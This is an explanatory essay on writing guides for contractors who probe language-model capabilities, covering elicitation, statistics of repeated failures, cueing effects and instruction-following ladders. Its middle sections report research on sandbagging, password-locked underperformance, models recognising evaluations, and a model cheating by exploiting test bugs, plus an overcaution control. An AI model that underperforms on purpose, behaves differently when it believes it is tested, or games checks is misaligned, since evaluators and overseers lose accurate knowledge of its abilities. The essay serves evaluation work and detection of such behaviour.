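# Guides for contractors who probe the capabilities of language models

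## Why people are hired to probe language models, and what a guide does

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that produces text in reply to text. The companies that build these models and the outside organisations that evaluate them often need to know whether a model can do a particular thing, such as meet a dozen conditions at once or find the error in its own arithmetic. One way to find out is to pay contractors, who need not be AI specialists, to probe the model. Probing means conversing with a model to learn whether, and under what conditions, it shows a given capability. Contractors work from a guide, which consists of the written instructions, examples and forms for the job.

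Evaluators more commonly use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. But Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, argue that human testers help where no reliable benchmark exists yet and nobody has enough experience with the new system to know what a good one would measure. They were writing about outside experts who look for risks, but their argument also applies to probing because it doesn't depend on the tester being an expert or wanting the model to misbehave.

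Newcomers lack a feel for these systems. One speaker in Asterisk's *Intelligence Testing* said that useful work with a language model rests on a "big tower of intuition", most of it probably specific to one person's set-up. Guide writers try to explain some of that intuition in a way a stranger can follow.

### Talking to a model

The prompt is the text a person sends, which can be a question, an instruction, or a whole conversation so far. Many products also put a system prompt in front of it. A University of Virginia teaching page describes this as a hidden prompt that sets rules of behaviour for the entire conversation, such as tone, role or safety constraints. A contractor may therefore be testing the model together with instructions they cannot see.

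The context is all the input the model has when it writes its next word. Developers measure its maximum size, the context window, in tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Glossary* likens the window to a "working memory", as opposed to the text used to train the model. If a contractor corrected the model ten messages ago, the correction is still in the context, so the model has had help if it now answers correctly. Starting a new conversation clears the context, unless the product carries notes over from one conversation to the next.

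Models write one token at a time. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. This drawing is sampling. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the top scores. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

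If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and more than 99% of the time at 0.2. The University of Virginia page gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for focused answers and 0.8 to 1.0 for varied ones, and lists temperature among the settings available only to people who use the model through a programming interface (an API). A contractor using an ordinary chat window works at whatever temperature someone else chose. Either way, the same prompt can succeed one day and fail the next because of random sampling alone.

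How a contractor gets an answer from a model depends on how the model was trained. The first training stage teaches a model only to predict the next word of a document, and Anthropic notes that models at that stage are not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. If asked for the capital of Peru, such a model may continue with four more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. To get the answer, the contractor has to write a text whose natural next words are the answer. A chat model has been trained further to follow instructions, so the contractor can ask it directly. It still answers by predicting text, but in the character of an assistant, and a refusal or a clumsy reply may reflect that character more than a lack of ability.

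The other difference is tools. Developers can wrap a model in a program that runs code, searches the web or opens files at the model's request and puts the results back into the context. A model that gets long multiplication wrong on its own may get it right with a calculator, so a contractor's record of whether it can multiply is incomplete without a note of which tools were switched on.

### Probing and its neighbours

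The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot that helps distinguish probing from the activities around it. In *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe the pilot's seven applications, which came from five organisations, and its three scenarios, including a meal planner. NIST (2025) published the prompts, the testers' instructions and the questionnaires with the results, so the meal planner can serve as the example throughout.

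NIST's "model testing" amounts to a small benchmark. The evaluators wrote eight prompts for the planner in advance, including a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs "considering my nut allergies". The prompts stay the same whatever the planner answers, even the two that open with "Actually, this is what I meant". *ChatBench* (2025) contrasts fixed questions like these with real conversations, which are far more variable and open to misunderstanding. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, model testing is meant to confirm claimed capabilities, so it leaves out any capability that nobody has claimed.

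Labellers judge outputs that already exist. For *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks* (2025), 2,104 hired annotators scored 11,291 single-exchange conversations and 2,081 longer ones on a scale from 1 to 7, with at least three people scoring each conversation. In the NIST pilot, seven annotators did similar work on 508 dialogues. A labeller can find that a recipe is poor, but can't find out whether the planner would have produced a better one on a second request.

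Red-teaming is adversarial, and a single clear failure counts as a result. NIST told its red-teamers to make the planner produce recipes with allergenic or otherwise prohibited ingredients, or withhold food content that the user had asked for. The pilot's field testers instead stood in for ordinary users. They planned a meal around their own diet, stopped when they felt they had the information they needed, and filled in a questionnaire. This works well for learning what the planner is like to use but poorly for finding its limits, because a user who is satisfied by the second message stops long before reaching them.

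A contractor probing the same planner might test whether it can keep accounting for a nut allergy over thirty messages when the user has mentioned it only once. If it fails, the contractor tries again in a fresh conversation, adds a reminder, asks for a check of the ingredients, and notes which of these fixed the problem. The result describes what the planner can do and under what conditions. The contractor may also conclude that the planner can't do the task, which requires more evidence than the single successful attack a red-teamer needs.

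These kinds of work overlap. Ahmad and colleagues describe exploratory red-teaming, in which testers get open-ended instructions and choose how to test the model. One of their sample questions, about a model's current capabilities in the natural sciences, is also a probing question. *ChatBench* overlaps in a different way, by turning benchmark questions into conversations between users and a model. The overlap with red-teaming is useful because researchers have studied instructions for red-teamers far more than instructions for probers. But a finding about red-teaming instructions applies to probing only if it does not depend on the tester wanting the model to fail.

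### Barnes's proposal

Beth Barnes set out an early plan for this kind of manual in *More detailed proposal for measuring alignment of current models*, posted on 20 November 2021 (GreaterWrong, 2021). She later ran the evaluations project at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had contractors converse with models in 2022. Her plan was to measure how often a model obviously does worse at a task than it is capable of, in a way that let different organisations compare results. She counted a model as capable even if the ability showed only after a change of prompt or some light further training. In a related post, *Call for research on evaluating alignment*, she argues that this kind of work does not need high levels of machine-learning or coding experience.

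To judge whether a model fell short of its ability, a labeller needs to know what good performance on the task looks like and what the model could have done. Probing is meant to supply the second. In the minimum version of the plan, researchers with long experience of language models go through a sample of interactions, note which capabilities come up, and write down their best guess about each. Barnes's sample list puts writing in the right language and at the right length on the "capable" side, and getting facts correct on the other. Researchers could then refine the list by size or type of model, or check it by varying prompts, by further training, or against known benchmarks.

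Such lists go out of date. Barnes listed mental arithmetic with more than a few digits and writing answers that meet four criteria at once as things the largest models of 2021 probably could not do. A labeller who used that list today would conclude that a model lacks an ability when it is really doing less than it can.

In a further step, labellers work without the fixed list. They learn to use an interactive interface and assess the capability themselves on the task at hand, by rewording prompts or asking the model about related matters. The order of work is the part of the plan that later guides can adopt directly. Researchers first try the assessment themselves, to see what is feasible and how to do it, and only then write instructions for the labellers. They answer the labellers' questions, compare the labellers' verdicts with their own, trace wrong verdicts to the confusion behind them,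 and revise the instructions. Once enough verdicts are correct, they put all the necessary information into one manual, document how they generate the test prompts (in secret if necessary, so that developers cannot train on them), and run the evaluation on many models.

The accuracy required depends on the use. Barnes would accept a rough first version if the differences between models were still clear. In the long run, she wanted enough accuracy for guarantees such as "<2% of model outputs are obviously misaligned". Even if the true rate is 1% and labellers catch every case, they will report about 4% if they also mistakenly flag 3% of the good outputs. No guarantee below 2% is then possible until better instructions or better labellers reduce the mistakes.

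Barnes expected this to take "substantial back-and-forth" with the labellers, and thought she would need to find out which of them could do the task well. A specialist labelling company might be suitable, but otherwise she expected to need contractors from Upwork or similar platforms, and not just Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for very small tasks. The proposal reports no trial, so these are a practitioner's expectations, and Barnes adds that she does not know all the details of making such work go well. Checking contractors' labels against researchers' labels can teach contractors to judge a model as the researchers do, but if the researchers underrate the model, well-trained contractors will too.

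### The parts of a guide

A usable guide has six parts. The table shows each part as written for the meal planner and the failure it is meant to prevent.

| Part | Example for the meal planner | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The developer must decide whether to offer the planner to people with allergies. | The contractor collects odd or embarrassing answers that bear on no decision. |
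| Capability | Keeping an ingredient restriction in force after one mention. A single recipe with nuts makes the attempt a failure. | Two contractors test different things under one name, or accept a fluent answer as a correct one. |
| Task | Plan a week of dinners, changing the guests, the budget and the cuisine on the way. | Contractors all try the same easy case, or cases too different to compare. |
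| Elicitation steps | After a slip, start afresh and ask for a list of restrictions before each recipe. If that fails, ask for a check of every ingredient. | The contractor takes the first bad answer for inability. |
| Limits | Ten attempts in two hours. Never point out the offending ingredient. | The contractor gives the answer away, or carries on until luck provides a success. |
| Record form | Transcript, settings, help given, and the outcome of every attempt. | Nobody can check the claim, or see how many failures came before the success. |

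Instructions for red-teamers already contain most of this. Ahmad and colleagues list their contents as a description of the model with its known capabilities and limitations, its existing safeguards, how to use the interface, which areas to test first, and how to document results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews past exercises and finds that instructions for people typically open with an objective and often say what not to do.

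A capability guide needs to give more space to elicitation, the work of bringing a capability out, than either of those accounts does. METR (2024), the evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC's project, gives two reasons to put active effort into elicitation. First, once a model is widely available, its users will try many approaches, and it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tooling might achieve. Second, outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted the model to fail a particular test while it keeps most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do if evaluators try many approaches. A newcomer may not know to vary the approach, as an experienced researcher would, so the guide has to include the steps for doing so.

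The definition of the capability must include a rule for telling success from failure, because judges can easily be unsure which they are seeing. In the NIST pilot, before calibration, annotators were asked 741 times whether an application had broken its guardrail (the rule on what it may and may not tell the user), and they answered "unable to determine" 111 times, or 15%. They were unsure this often even though they were reading finished dialogues and didn't have to keep a conversation going. The travel scenario's instructions prevent such doubt better than most because they include an indisputable case, a suggestion to drive from San Diego to Honolulu.

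The questionnaire that NIST gave its red-teamers is a reasonable starting point for the record form. Testers reported how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded, so a success rate can be calculated. They also rated the effort involved from 1 to 5, and said whether it was obvious when a violation had occurred and whether they had to change strategy. But they answered only once per scenario, after the task. Someone probing a capability needs to fill in a line for each attempt as it happens, because the finding is which change turned a failure into a success.

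## What a conversation can show about a capability

Suppose the meal planner puts peanuts in a recipe at message twenty, although the user mentioned a nut allergy at the start. The contractor now knows what the planner did once, but not whether it can keep to the restriction. Answering that requires a definition of "can". Barnes's proposal gives two sufficient conditions. A model is capable of task X if somebody can get it to do X by a method that draws on ability it already has, such as rewording the prompt, training it further on far less data than its original training used, or altering its internal workings. It is also capable of X if it can do another task Y, and evaluators know that it needs to do X to do Y.

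*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, uses the same conditions. Either one is enough to show a capability, but neither is necessary, so a model that has met neither may still have the capability, perhaps because nobody has found the right prompt or thought of a suitable Y. According to a footnote, the definition the paper builds on these conditions has "various problems and subtleties". The footnote doesn't explain them, but a contractor will run into several.

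### Capability, default behaviour and willingness

Default behaviour is what a model does when someone first asks in an ordinary way. A meal-planning model that leaves calorie counts out of its recipes, but adds them correctly on request, has a capability that its default behaviour doesn't show. Willingness here means whether a model attempts a task, with no claim about what goes on inside it. If the meal planner declines to plan a week at 600 calories a day, the contractor has learned nothing about whether it can do the arithmetic.

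The Codex researchers measured the gap between default behaviour and capability. They put three worked examples before each of 158 programming problems, using correct examples in one version and examples with subtle bugs, such as an off-by-one count, in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the difference grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code regardless of what came before helped only a little. Since the same model did better after correct examples, the researchers concluded that it could write better code than it was producing.

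They also raise an objection to their own reading. The buggy examples might have been so unfamiliar that the model really could not write good code after seeing them. They think this unlikely, because Codex learned from code full of ordinary bugs. Still, the objection shows that the claim "can write correct code" is incomplete unless it states the conditions. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests the wording "model f has capability g over domain A", where the domain is a stated set of inputs. For the planner, the domain might be conversations in English of up to thirty messages in which the user states one restriction in plain words.

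### Successes that may not count

The simplest way for a model to succeed without having a capability is to guess. On a question with four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, but gets five such questions right in a row only about once in a thousand tries. So one right answer doesn't establish that anyone "got the model to do X". *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives each task a probability of success and counts the task as feasible for the model only if that probability reaches a chosen threshold, which separates stable capability from lucky guesses. A guide can use this idea by setting the threshold before the work starts, for example at eight successes in ten.

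A memorised answer is harder to spot, because it will be right every time. Take the puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents. This puzzle may appear thousands of times in a model's training text. The contractor can raise the total to $1.30, which should change the answer to 15 cents. A model that still answers 5 cents was reciting. The contractor can then replace the bat and ball with a racket and a shuttlecock, and the answer should still be 15 cents. If the model's answers change correctly with the prices and stay the same when only the objects change, over a number of such variants, recitation is no longer a good explanation.

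A model may also be able to do a task without the capability a person would need for it, so success at the task doesn't always show that the model has that capability. For example, scaling a recipe from four people to six seems to require multiplication, but the model may have memorized the recipe for six from its training text. Evaluators can sometimes test for this by removing the material the capability would work on. If a model answers questions about a passage just as well after the contractor deletes the passage, it didn't need to read the passage to answer them.

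A contractor can also give away the answer in the prompt. Barnes offers a useful rule that a better prompt counts as evidence of hidden ability only if it adds no information about the task, meaning that it wouldn't help a human do better. Telling the planner that Thursday's satay contains peanuts clearly fails this rule. Asking it to compare every recipe with the user's restrictions is a less clear case, since the request doesn't locate the mistake but might well help a careless human cook. It is sensible to allow such a request and record it as help, so that the claim becomes "can do it when asked to check".

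If a model solves a problem once in fifty fresh conversations, and nobody could plausibly hit on the solution by chance, that success refutes the claim that the capability is absent. It doesn't show that the capability is robustly present, but *Foundational Challenges* allows for an intermediate claim, that it is partially present. The success rate is very uncertain, since a standard 95% interval for one success in fifty attempts runs from about 0.05% to 11%. If the true rate is 2%, someone who tries 150 times has a 95% chance of at least one success. That may be good enough for a programmer with an automatic test that picks out the working answer, but it is useless to a cook who needs to know what an allergic guest can safely eat.

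The definition is hardest to apply when a model succeeds only after fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. The fine-tuning may have brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. Barnes requires it to use much less data than the original training did, but original training uses so much text that almost any fine-tuning meets this requirement. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that standard measures such as accuracy do not cleanly separate eliciting an ability from teaching one, and that a latent capability can look the same as an absent one if evaluators compare only behaviour. The amount of data still helps to tell them apart at the extremes. If a single worked example turns failure into success, most of the ability was probably there before, because one example can hardly teach a whole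 subject. That inference is much weaker after ten thousand examples. Contractors can rarely fine-tune a model themselves, but they may be given a fine-tuned one, and their finding then applies to that version.

### Clever Hans and the blind questioner

Around 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. His owner, the retired schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten, asked questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans did well when the questioner knew the answer and stood in view, and failed when either condition was missing. Questioners were unknowingly making tiny movements of the head and body as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them.

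A contractor's messages can give a model the same kind of cue as body language. Many people write "Are you sure?" only after a wrong answer. With a contractor who does this, a model that guesses among four options and never repeats a guess will be right 25% of the time with no such message, 50% with up to one, 75% with up to two and always with up to three, without knowing anything about the subject. Contractors also reveal answers when they describe the correct option more fully than the others, praise a promising partial step, or ask a follow-up question that makes sense only if one particular answer is true.

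Pfungst's control works for language models too. A questioner who doesn't know the answer holds the conversation, and someone who does judges the transcript. If the model succeeds less often than it does with an informed questioner, the informed questioner was probably supplying part of the answer. A contractor who works alone can write the follow-up messages in advance and send the same ones after right and wrong answers. If "Are you sure?" turns many right answers into wrong ones, the message was steering the model. Successes that came only after the message then can't count as unaided, though the model may still have had the answer.

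### Why one success outweighs many failures

A model can do something if there is at least one way of getting it to do so. One good example proves this, while disproving it would mean ruling out every way, including those nobody has thought of. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats successes as a lower bound on what the system can do. It even calls a completed task conclusive, but that is true only once the evaluator has ruled out guessing, memory and leaked cues. When a model fails, no such check can rule out the possibility that it has the ability and the attempt didn't bring it out. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) notes that a claim that a model cannot do X is "only as good as the effort spent asking".

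*What Lies Beyond Perception* also identifies an exception. If a system can't distinguish two inputs, it must treat them the same way, so when the right answers differ, it will get one of them wrong except by luck. For example, if a chat program strips out colour before passing a message to the model, the model has no information about which word the user marked in red, however the contractor phrases the question. But this argument depends on knowing how the system receives its input, which the conversation alone won't show.

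### What a run of failures rules out

Repeated failure is still evidence, and for a given prompt its strength is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

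The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*.

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Approximation 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% |

If a model fails all twenty attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is about 14%. This means that if the true rate were above 14%, twenty straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 14%. These limits are looser than most people expect. The Codex paper shows eight attempts at a short function that recognises prime numbers, all wrong. If they are a fair sample, the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate for that prompt is still 31%.

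The attempts have to be independent, so each needs a fresh conversation where the model has no earlier mistakes to copy or avoid.

The limit also covers only the prompts tried, with the same model, settings and tools. The *p* in the formula is the success rate of one way of asking. Sixty failures with one wording put the limit at about 5% for that wording, but another wording might succeed nine times in ten. If the contractor instead drew sixty prompts at random from a large stock, the limit would apply to the average success rate over the stock, but still not to prompts that nobody had written. More repetitions don't help with this, and neither do more contractors if they all ask in the same way. Sixty failures therefore support only a narrow claim, such as "no success in sixty fresh conversations with this prompt, without tools".

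### Why a capable model may fail

Weak prompting is the most common reason a conversation understates a capability. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models can tell a transcript of a test from a transcript of real use. Questions that drew good answers from one model could do little better than chance with another, so the researchers searched a stock of twenty for the best set of up to five for each model. Anyone who had tried only the unsuitable questions would have underrated the ability. A guide guards against this with graded elicitation steps.

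Obstacles that have nothing to do with the capability under test can also stop a model. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists policy refusals, CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors) and infrastructure failures among them. An advantage of having a person in the conversation is that they can clear these obstacles by hand, which is feasible in a small study but impractical over hundreds of tasks. The contractor should clear only the obstacle. For example, they can reload a page that timed out, but they shouldn't find the right page for a model that is supposed to search for it.

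A model may also underperform deliberately, which is called sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, because the model has the capability but strategically performs worse in response to the context, typically an evaluation. Sandbagging is harder to recognize in a transcript than a refusal, since a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake.

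In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether specialists could tell when a model was holding back on tests. One team prepared five models, training two to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary prompts and examine the models' internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three normal models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored both underperformers to full performance, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back.

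Because people had trained these models to underperform, the study shows how hard the behaviour is to detect, but not how often it arises without such training. Contractors with only a chat window have far fewer ways to detect it than the second team had. Guide writers shouldn't ask contractors to judge whether a model is sandbagging, and should warn them that odd habits are poor evidence of it.

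Someone who doesn't know the answers to multiple-choice questions scores at about chance, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. With forty questions of four options each, a guesser averages ten right and gets three or fewer only about once in 200 tries. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this check from clinical neuropsychology, where it is used to expose patients who feign impairment, and applies it to small language models told to underperform. The models favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option, and the check missed them.

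In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 four-option questions to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model that outsiders can download and examine. It scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when told to underperform, far below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding a short suffix to the prompt, suggesting that the model was in real use, reversed 83% of the drop, which puts the score at about 51%. A score far below chance is therefore worth reporting as a possible sign of deliberate underperformance, though a score at chance doesn't rule it out.

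The effect of that suffix suggests how a result could be distorted when a model recognises a test. There is fairly strong evidence that models can do this. Li and colleagues had 12 models judge transcripts from a set of 746, of which 413 came from evaluations and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, without questioning the model. On a standard set of examples, the classifier scored 0.82 on the same scale at separating tests from real use.

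Neither result shows that models act on what they recognise. Li and colleagues measured recognition by asking for it, which leaves open whether models act on it unprompted. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this. In its experiments, adversarial text that heightened a model's awareness of being tested also increased its underperformance. The effect was largely absent from programming tasks, where models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform and then produced correct code. The proposed explanation is that code has to run, which leaves less room for a plausible failure. It is reasonable to expect more underperformance on tasks without such a check, although the experiments were designed to provoke it.

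A contractor can at least avoid making the test obvious. Nguyen and colleagues found that the prompts their classifier labelled as tests often had more structure and formatting, and that it could also label real users' mathematics questions as tests if they resembled benchmark problems. A contractor who writes to the meal planner as a tired parent would, with a half-remembered list of what is in the fridge, probably gives fewer signs of a test than one who pastes in a numbered specification. If the planner succeeds with the first style and fails with the second, the contractor has shown that it can do the task, but not why it failed. The planner may have recognised the test or, more simply, the specification may have been a worse prompt.

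## Turning a capability into a task that a contractor can carry out

When a developer wants to know whether a model "follows complex instructions," the guide writer first has to turn that phrase into a one-sentence claim that an attempt can support or contradict. Given only the phrase, one contractor might paste in a tax form and another might ask for a poem without the letter *s*, and their results couldn't be compared. A workable claim is "Asked once for a text of sixteen numbered lines, the model meets every one of *N* conditions stated in the message." This fixes what the contractor sends and what the model has to return, and leaves only *N* to vary.

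The guide writer then lists what the claim includes and excludes. Here it includes conditions on a line's word count and the words it must contain. It excludes tone, truth and whether the advice is any good, because two careful readers could disagree about those. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on 36 types of condition that a program could check, and acknowledges that this left out coherence, tone and factual accuracy. A model that passes such a test may still be very bad at sounding "friendly but firm", so the developer should report the narrow claim, not the phrase it came from.

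Conditions must also be compatible. For instance, six sentences of at least ten words each can't fit into a text of exactly fifty words. When Vasileva's program drew conditions at random, it rejected about 32% of the combinations of four and 98% of the combinations of twelve. A contractor who improvises a dozen conditions can easily set an impossible task and blame the model for failing it. It is safer for the guide writer to prepare the conditions in advance and check them for conflicts.

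### A ladder of difficulty

If a contractor tests a model only with 32 conditions and it fails, the contractor doesn't learn whether it could manage 30 or only 3. The contractor can find the model's approximate limit in a few steps by testing a series of levels, each twice as hard as the one before.

Choosing the levels requires some idea of what current models can do. In 2021, Barnes listed meeting four criteria at once as beyond the largest models. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, July 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of answers when given 10 rules, 75% with 20, 24% with 40, and none with 80. The weakest of the five models tested met all 10 rules in 59% of answers. But on Vasileva's conditions, published a month later, 12 of the 15 models fell below half with three conditions or fewer, and the strongest, GPT-5.5, fell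 below half at seven.

The two studies' results differ so much partly because they used different conditions. Many of Eliav's rules only require or forbid a word, while Vasileva's include sentences of steadily growing length and texts that correctly state their own word count. Barnes's "four criteria" is therefore out of date for some models and conditions but still about right for others. An assumption like this should be stated with its date, the model and the kind of condition.

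A ladder can become useless within a year. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, from 2025, asked 20 models for business reports containing up to 500 given words, and the best model included 68% of the 500. The software vendor Arize repeated the test around May 2026. According to its report, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, newer models scored 100% at 500 words, and GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words even at 5,000. A contractor testing these newer models with the 2025 ladder would have found no limit. GPT-5.5's answer at 5,000 words would still fail under a rule that every condition must hold, because 50 words were missing.

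The mix of conditions should stay the same from level to level, because some conditions are harder than others. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rates on single conditions as 98% for including keywords, 73% for a sentence count and 62% for a specific character count. If the upper levels contain more counting, the model may fail because of the counting rather than the number of conditions. The length of the text should also stay fixed, which is why the claim above specifies sixteen lines at every level.

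Adding conditions also makes a model more likely to miss at least one. Vasileva found that a model's misses on different conditions are nearly independent, so a model that meets each condition with probability *q* meets all *n* with a probability of about *q*ⁿ. The middle column of the table shows the *q* a model needs to meet every condition in eight answers out of ten. The last column applies the same arithmetic to the contractor, who also has *n* chances to make a mistake.

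| Conditions in one answer | Success rate needed on each condition | Correct answers wrongly failed if 1 check in 100 goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.4% | 2% |
| 4 | 94.6% | 4% |
| 8 | 97.2% | 8% |
| 16 | 98.6% | 15% |
| 32 | 99.3% | 28% |

A model that misses one condition in fifty can pass a task with 8 conditions and fail one with 32, even if no single condition has become harder to meet. In practice, the rate at which models meet each condition also falls as conditions are added. Across Vasileva's models, that rate averaged 71% with one condition and 41% with eight, and only 5.7% of answers met all eight. Contractors should therefore record how many conditions each answer met as well as whether it passed, so that the developer can see how much of a failure comes from misses accumulating across conditions.

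### A success criterion the contractor can apply alone

The criterion has to settle doubtful cases before they arise, such as whether "oven-ready" is one word or two, or whether "lemons" satisfies a requirement to use the word "lemon". Any reasonable answer will do as long as everyone uses the same one.

Contractors need to know whether near misses count. Vasileva also gave partial credit, so that 48 words instead of 50 earned about 0.96. On one condition, the models averaged 78.6% in partial credit but fully met it only 28.4% of the time. A contractor who accepts near misses would make a model look much more capable. Contractors are less likely to accept them if they check each condition separately instead of judging the answer as a whole. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which answers had to meet ten instructions. A language model acting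 as judge passed 65.7% of the answers, while a program that checked each instruction passed 21.3%. People may be stricter or more lenient than that judge, but they too can overlook a missing item in a fluent text.

Some failures have little to do with the capability. In Vasileva's test, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible requests that they failed, while the Llama models refused fewer than 1%. Claude 4.7 Opus moved from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. The form needs separate codes for refusals and cut-off answers, because "failed" alone wouldn't show what happened.

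A model can also meet a condition as worded but defeat its purpose. When Vasileva asked for blocks of code, 82.4% of the answers that passed contained empty blocks. The planner could similarly keep dinner under 500 calories by suggesting only three spoonfuls of soup.

A result can depend heavily on how evaluators score attempts in which the model cheats. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours,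 with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust.

A contractor's ten attempts can split in the same way. Suppose six are clean successes, three use a loophole and one fails. The success rate is 60% if loopholes count as failures, 86% if the contractor leaves them out and 90% if they count as successes. The model would therefore miss an 80% threshold under the first rule and meet it under the other two. The guide writer should choose one rule in advance and give loopholes their own code, so that anyone who prefers another rule can recalculate. METR also believes that the exact wording of a task can affect how often models cheat, so any ban on a shortcut should be worded identically in every attempt.

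### Controls, time and stopping

A control task is the same request without the difficulty under test. Here, the control asks for sixteen numbered lines with no conditions. If the model refuses or stops after nine lines, its failures on the ladder are weak evidence that it struggles with conditions. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a test of models that do office work with tools, uses a similar control. In one version of a scenario, a rule forbids some action, such as making a payment that lacks a second signature. In the matching version, there is no rule and the circumstances permit the action. A model that holds back in both versions is overcautious, and its restraint in the first is poor evidence that it follows rules.

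The contractor's checking also needs a control. Vasileva included 444 impossible requests, such as avoiding the letter *e* while including the word "telephone", and no model passed any of them. A coordinator can include one such request among the contractor's tasks, and a contractor who marks it as a success is not checking properly.

A time limit makes contractors' results comparable, since someone with a whole afternoon will try more than someone with twenty minutes. The guide writer should set it by doing the task and timing it. The stopping rule fixes the number of attempts in advance, so that a contractor can't run several sets and keep the best. A model that succeeds 60% of the time will get at least eight out of ten in about 17% of sets, but if the contractor can keep the best of three sets, the chance rises to 42%. Ten attempts still give only a rough estimate, because a model with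 a true rate of 80% reaches eight out of ten only about 68% of the time. The developer therefore needs the number of successes as well as the pass or fail result.

Each of the ten attempts should use a different set of conditions. Vasileva gave three models five tries at the same request, and they improved only about two-fifths as much as they would have if the tries had been independent, because the models tended to fail the same request repeatedly.

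### A sample guide

This one-page guide puts these choices together.

> **Meeting several conditions in one answer**
>
> Version 1, 7 October 2026. Review by 7 January 2027. Model and settings (the coordinator fills this in): ________
>
> 1. *Purpose.* The developer wants to tell users how many conditions they can put in one message.
> 2. *Task.* Each card contains a request for sixteen numbered instructions for a house-sitter, with 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 conditions. Half the conditions set the number of words in a line, and the other half name a word that a line must contain. Ignore style, spelling and the quality of the advice.
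> 3. *Control.* Send the card without conditions three times, each time in a new conversation. If any answer lacks sixteen lines of ordinary instructions, stop and call the coordinator.
> 4. *Each attempt.* Open a new conversation with tools off. Paste in the next card unchanged. Judge the first answer without replying to it.
> 5. *Success (S).* The answer has sixteen numbered lines and meets every condition. A word is anything between two spaces, so "oven-ready" is one word. The line number is not a word. "Lemons" does not count as "lemon". A line with nine words instead of ten makes the answer a failure (F).
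> 6. *Other outcomes.* Write R for a refusal and X for an answer that breaks off. Write L if the answer meets every condition but a line makes no sense as an instruction. If you cannot decide, write "?" and copy out the line. Only S counts as a success. After an X, send the same card once more.
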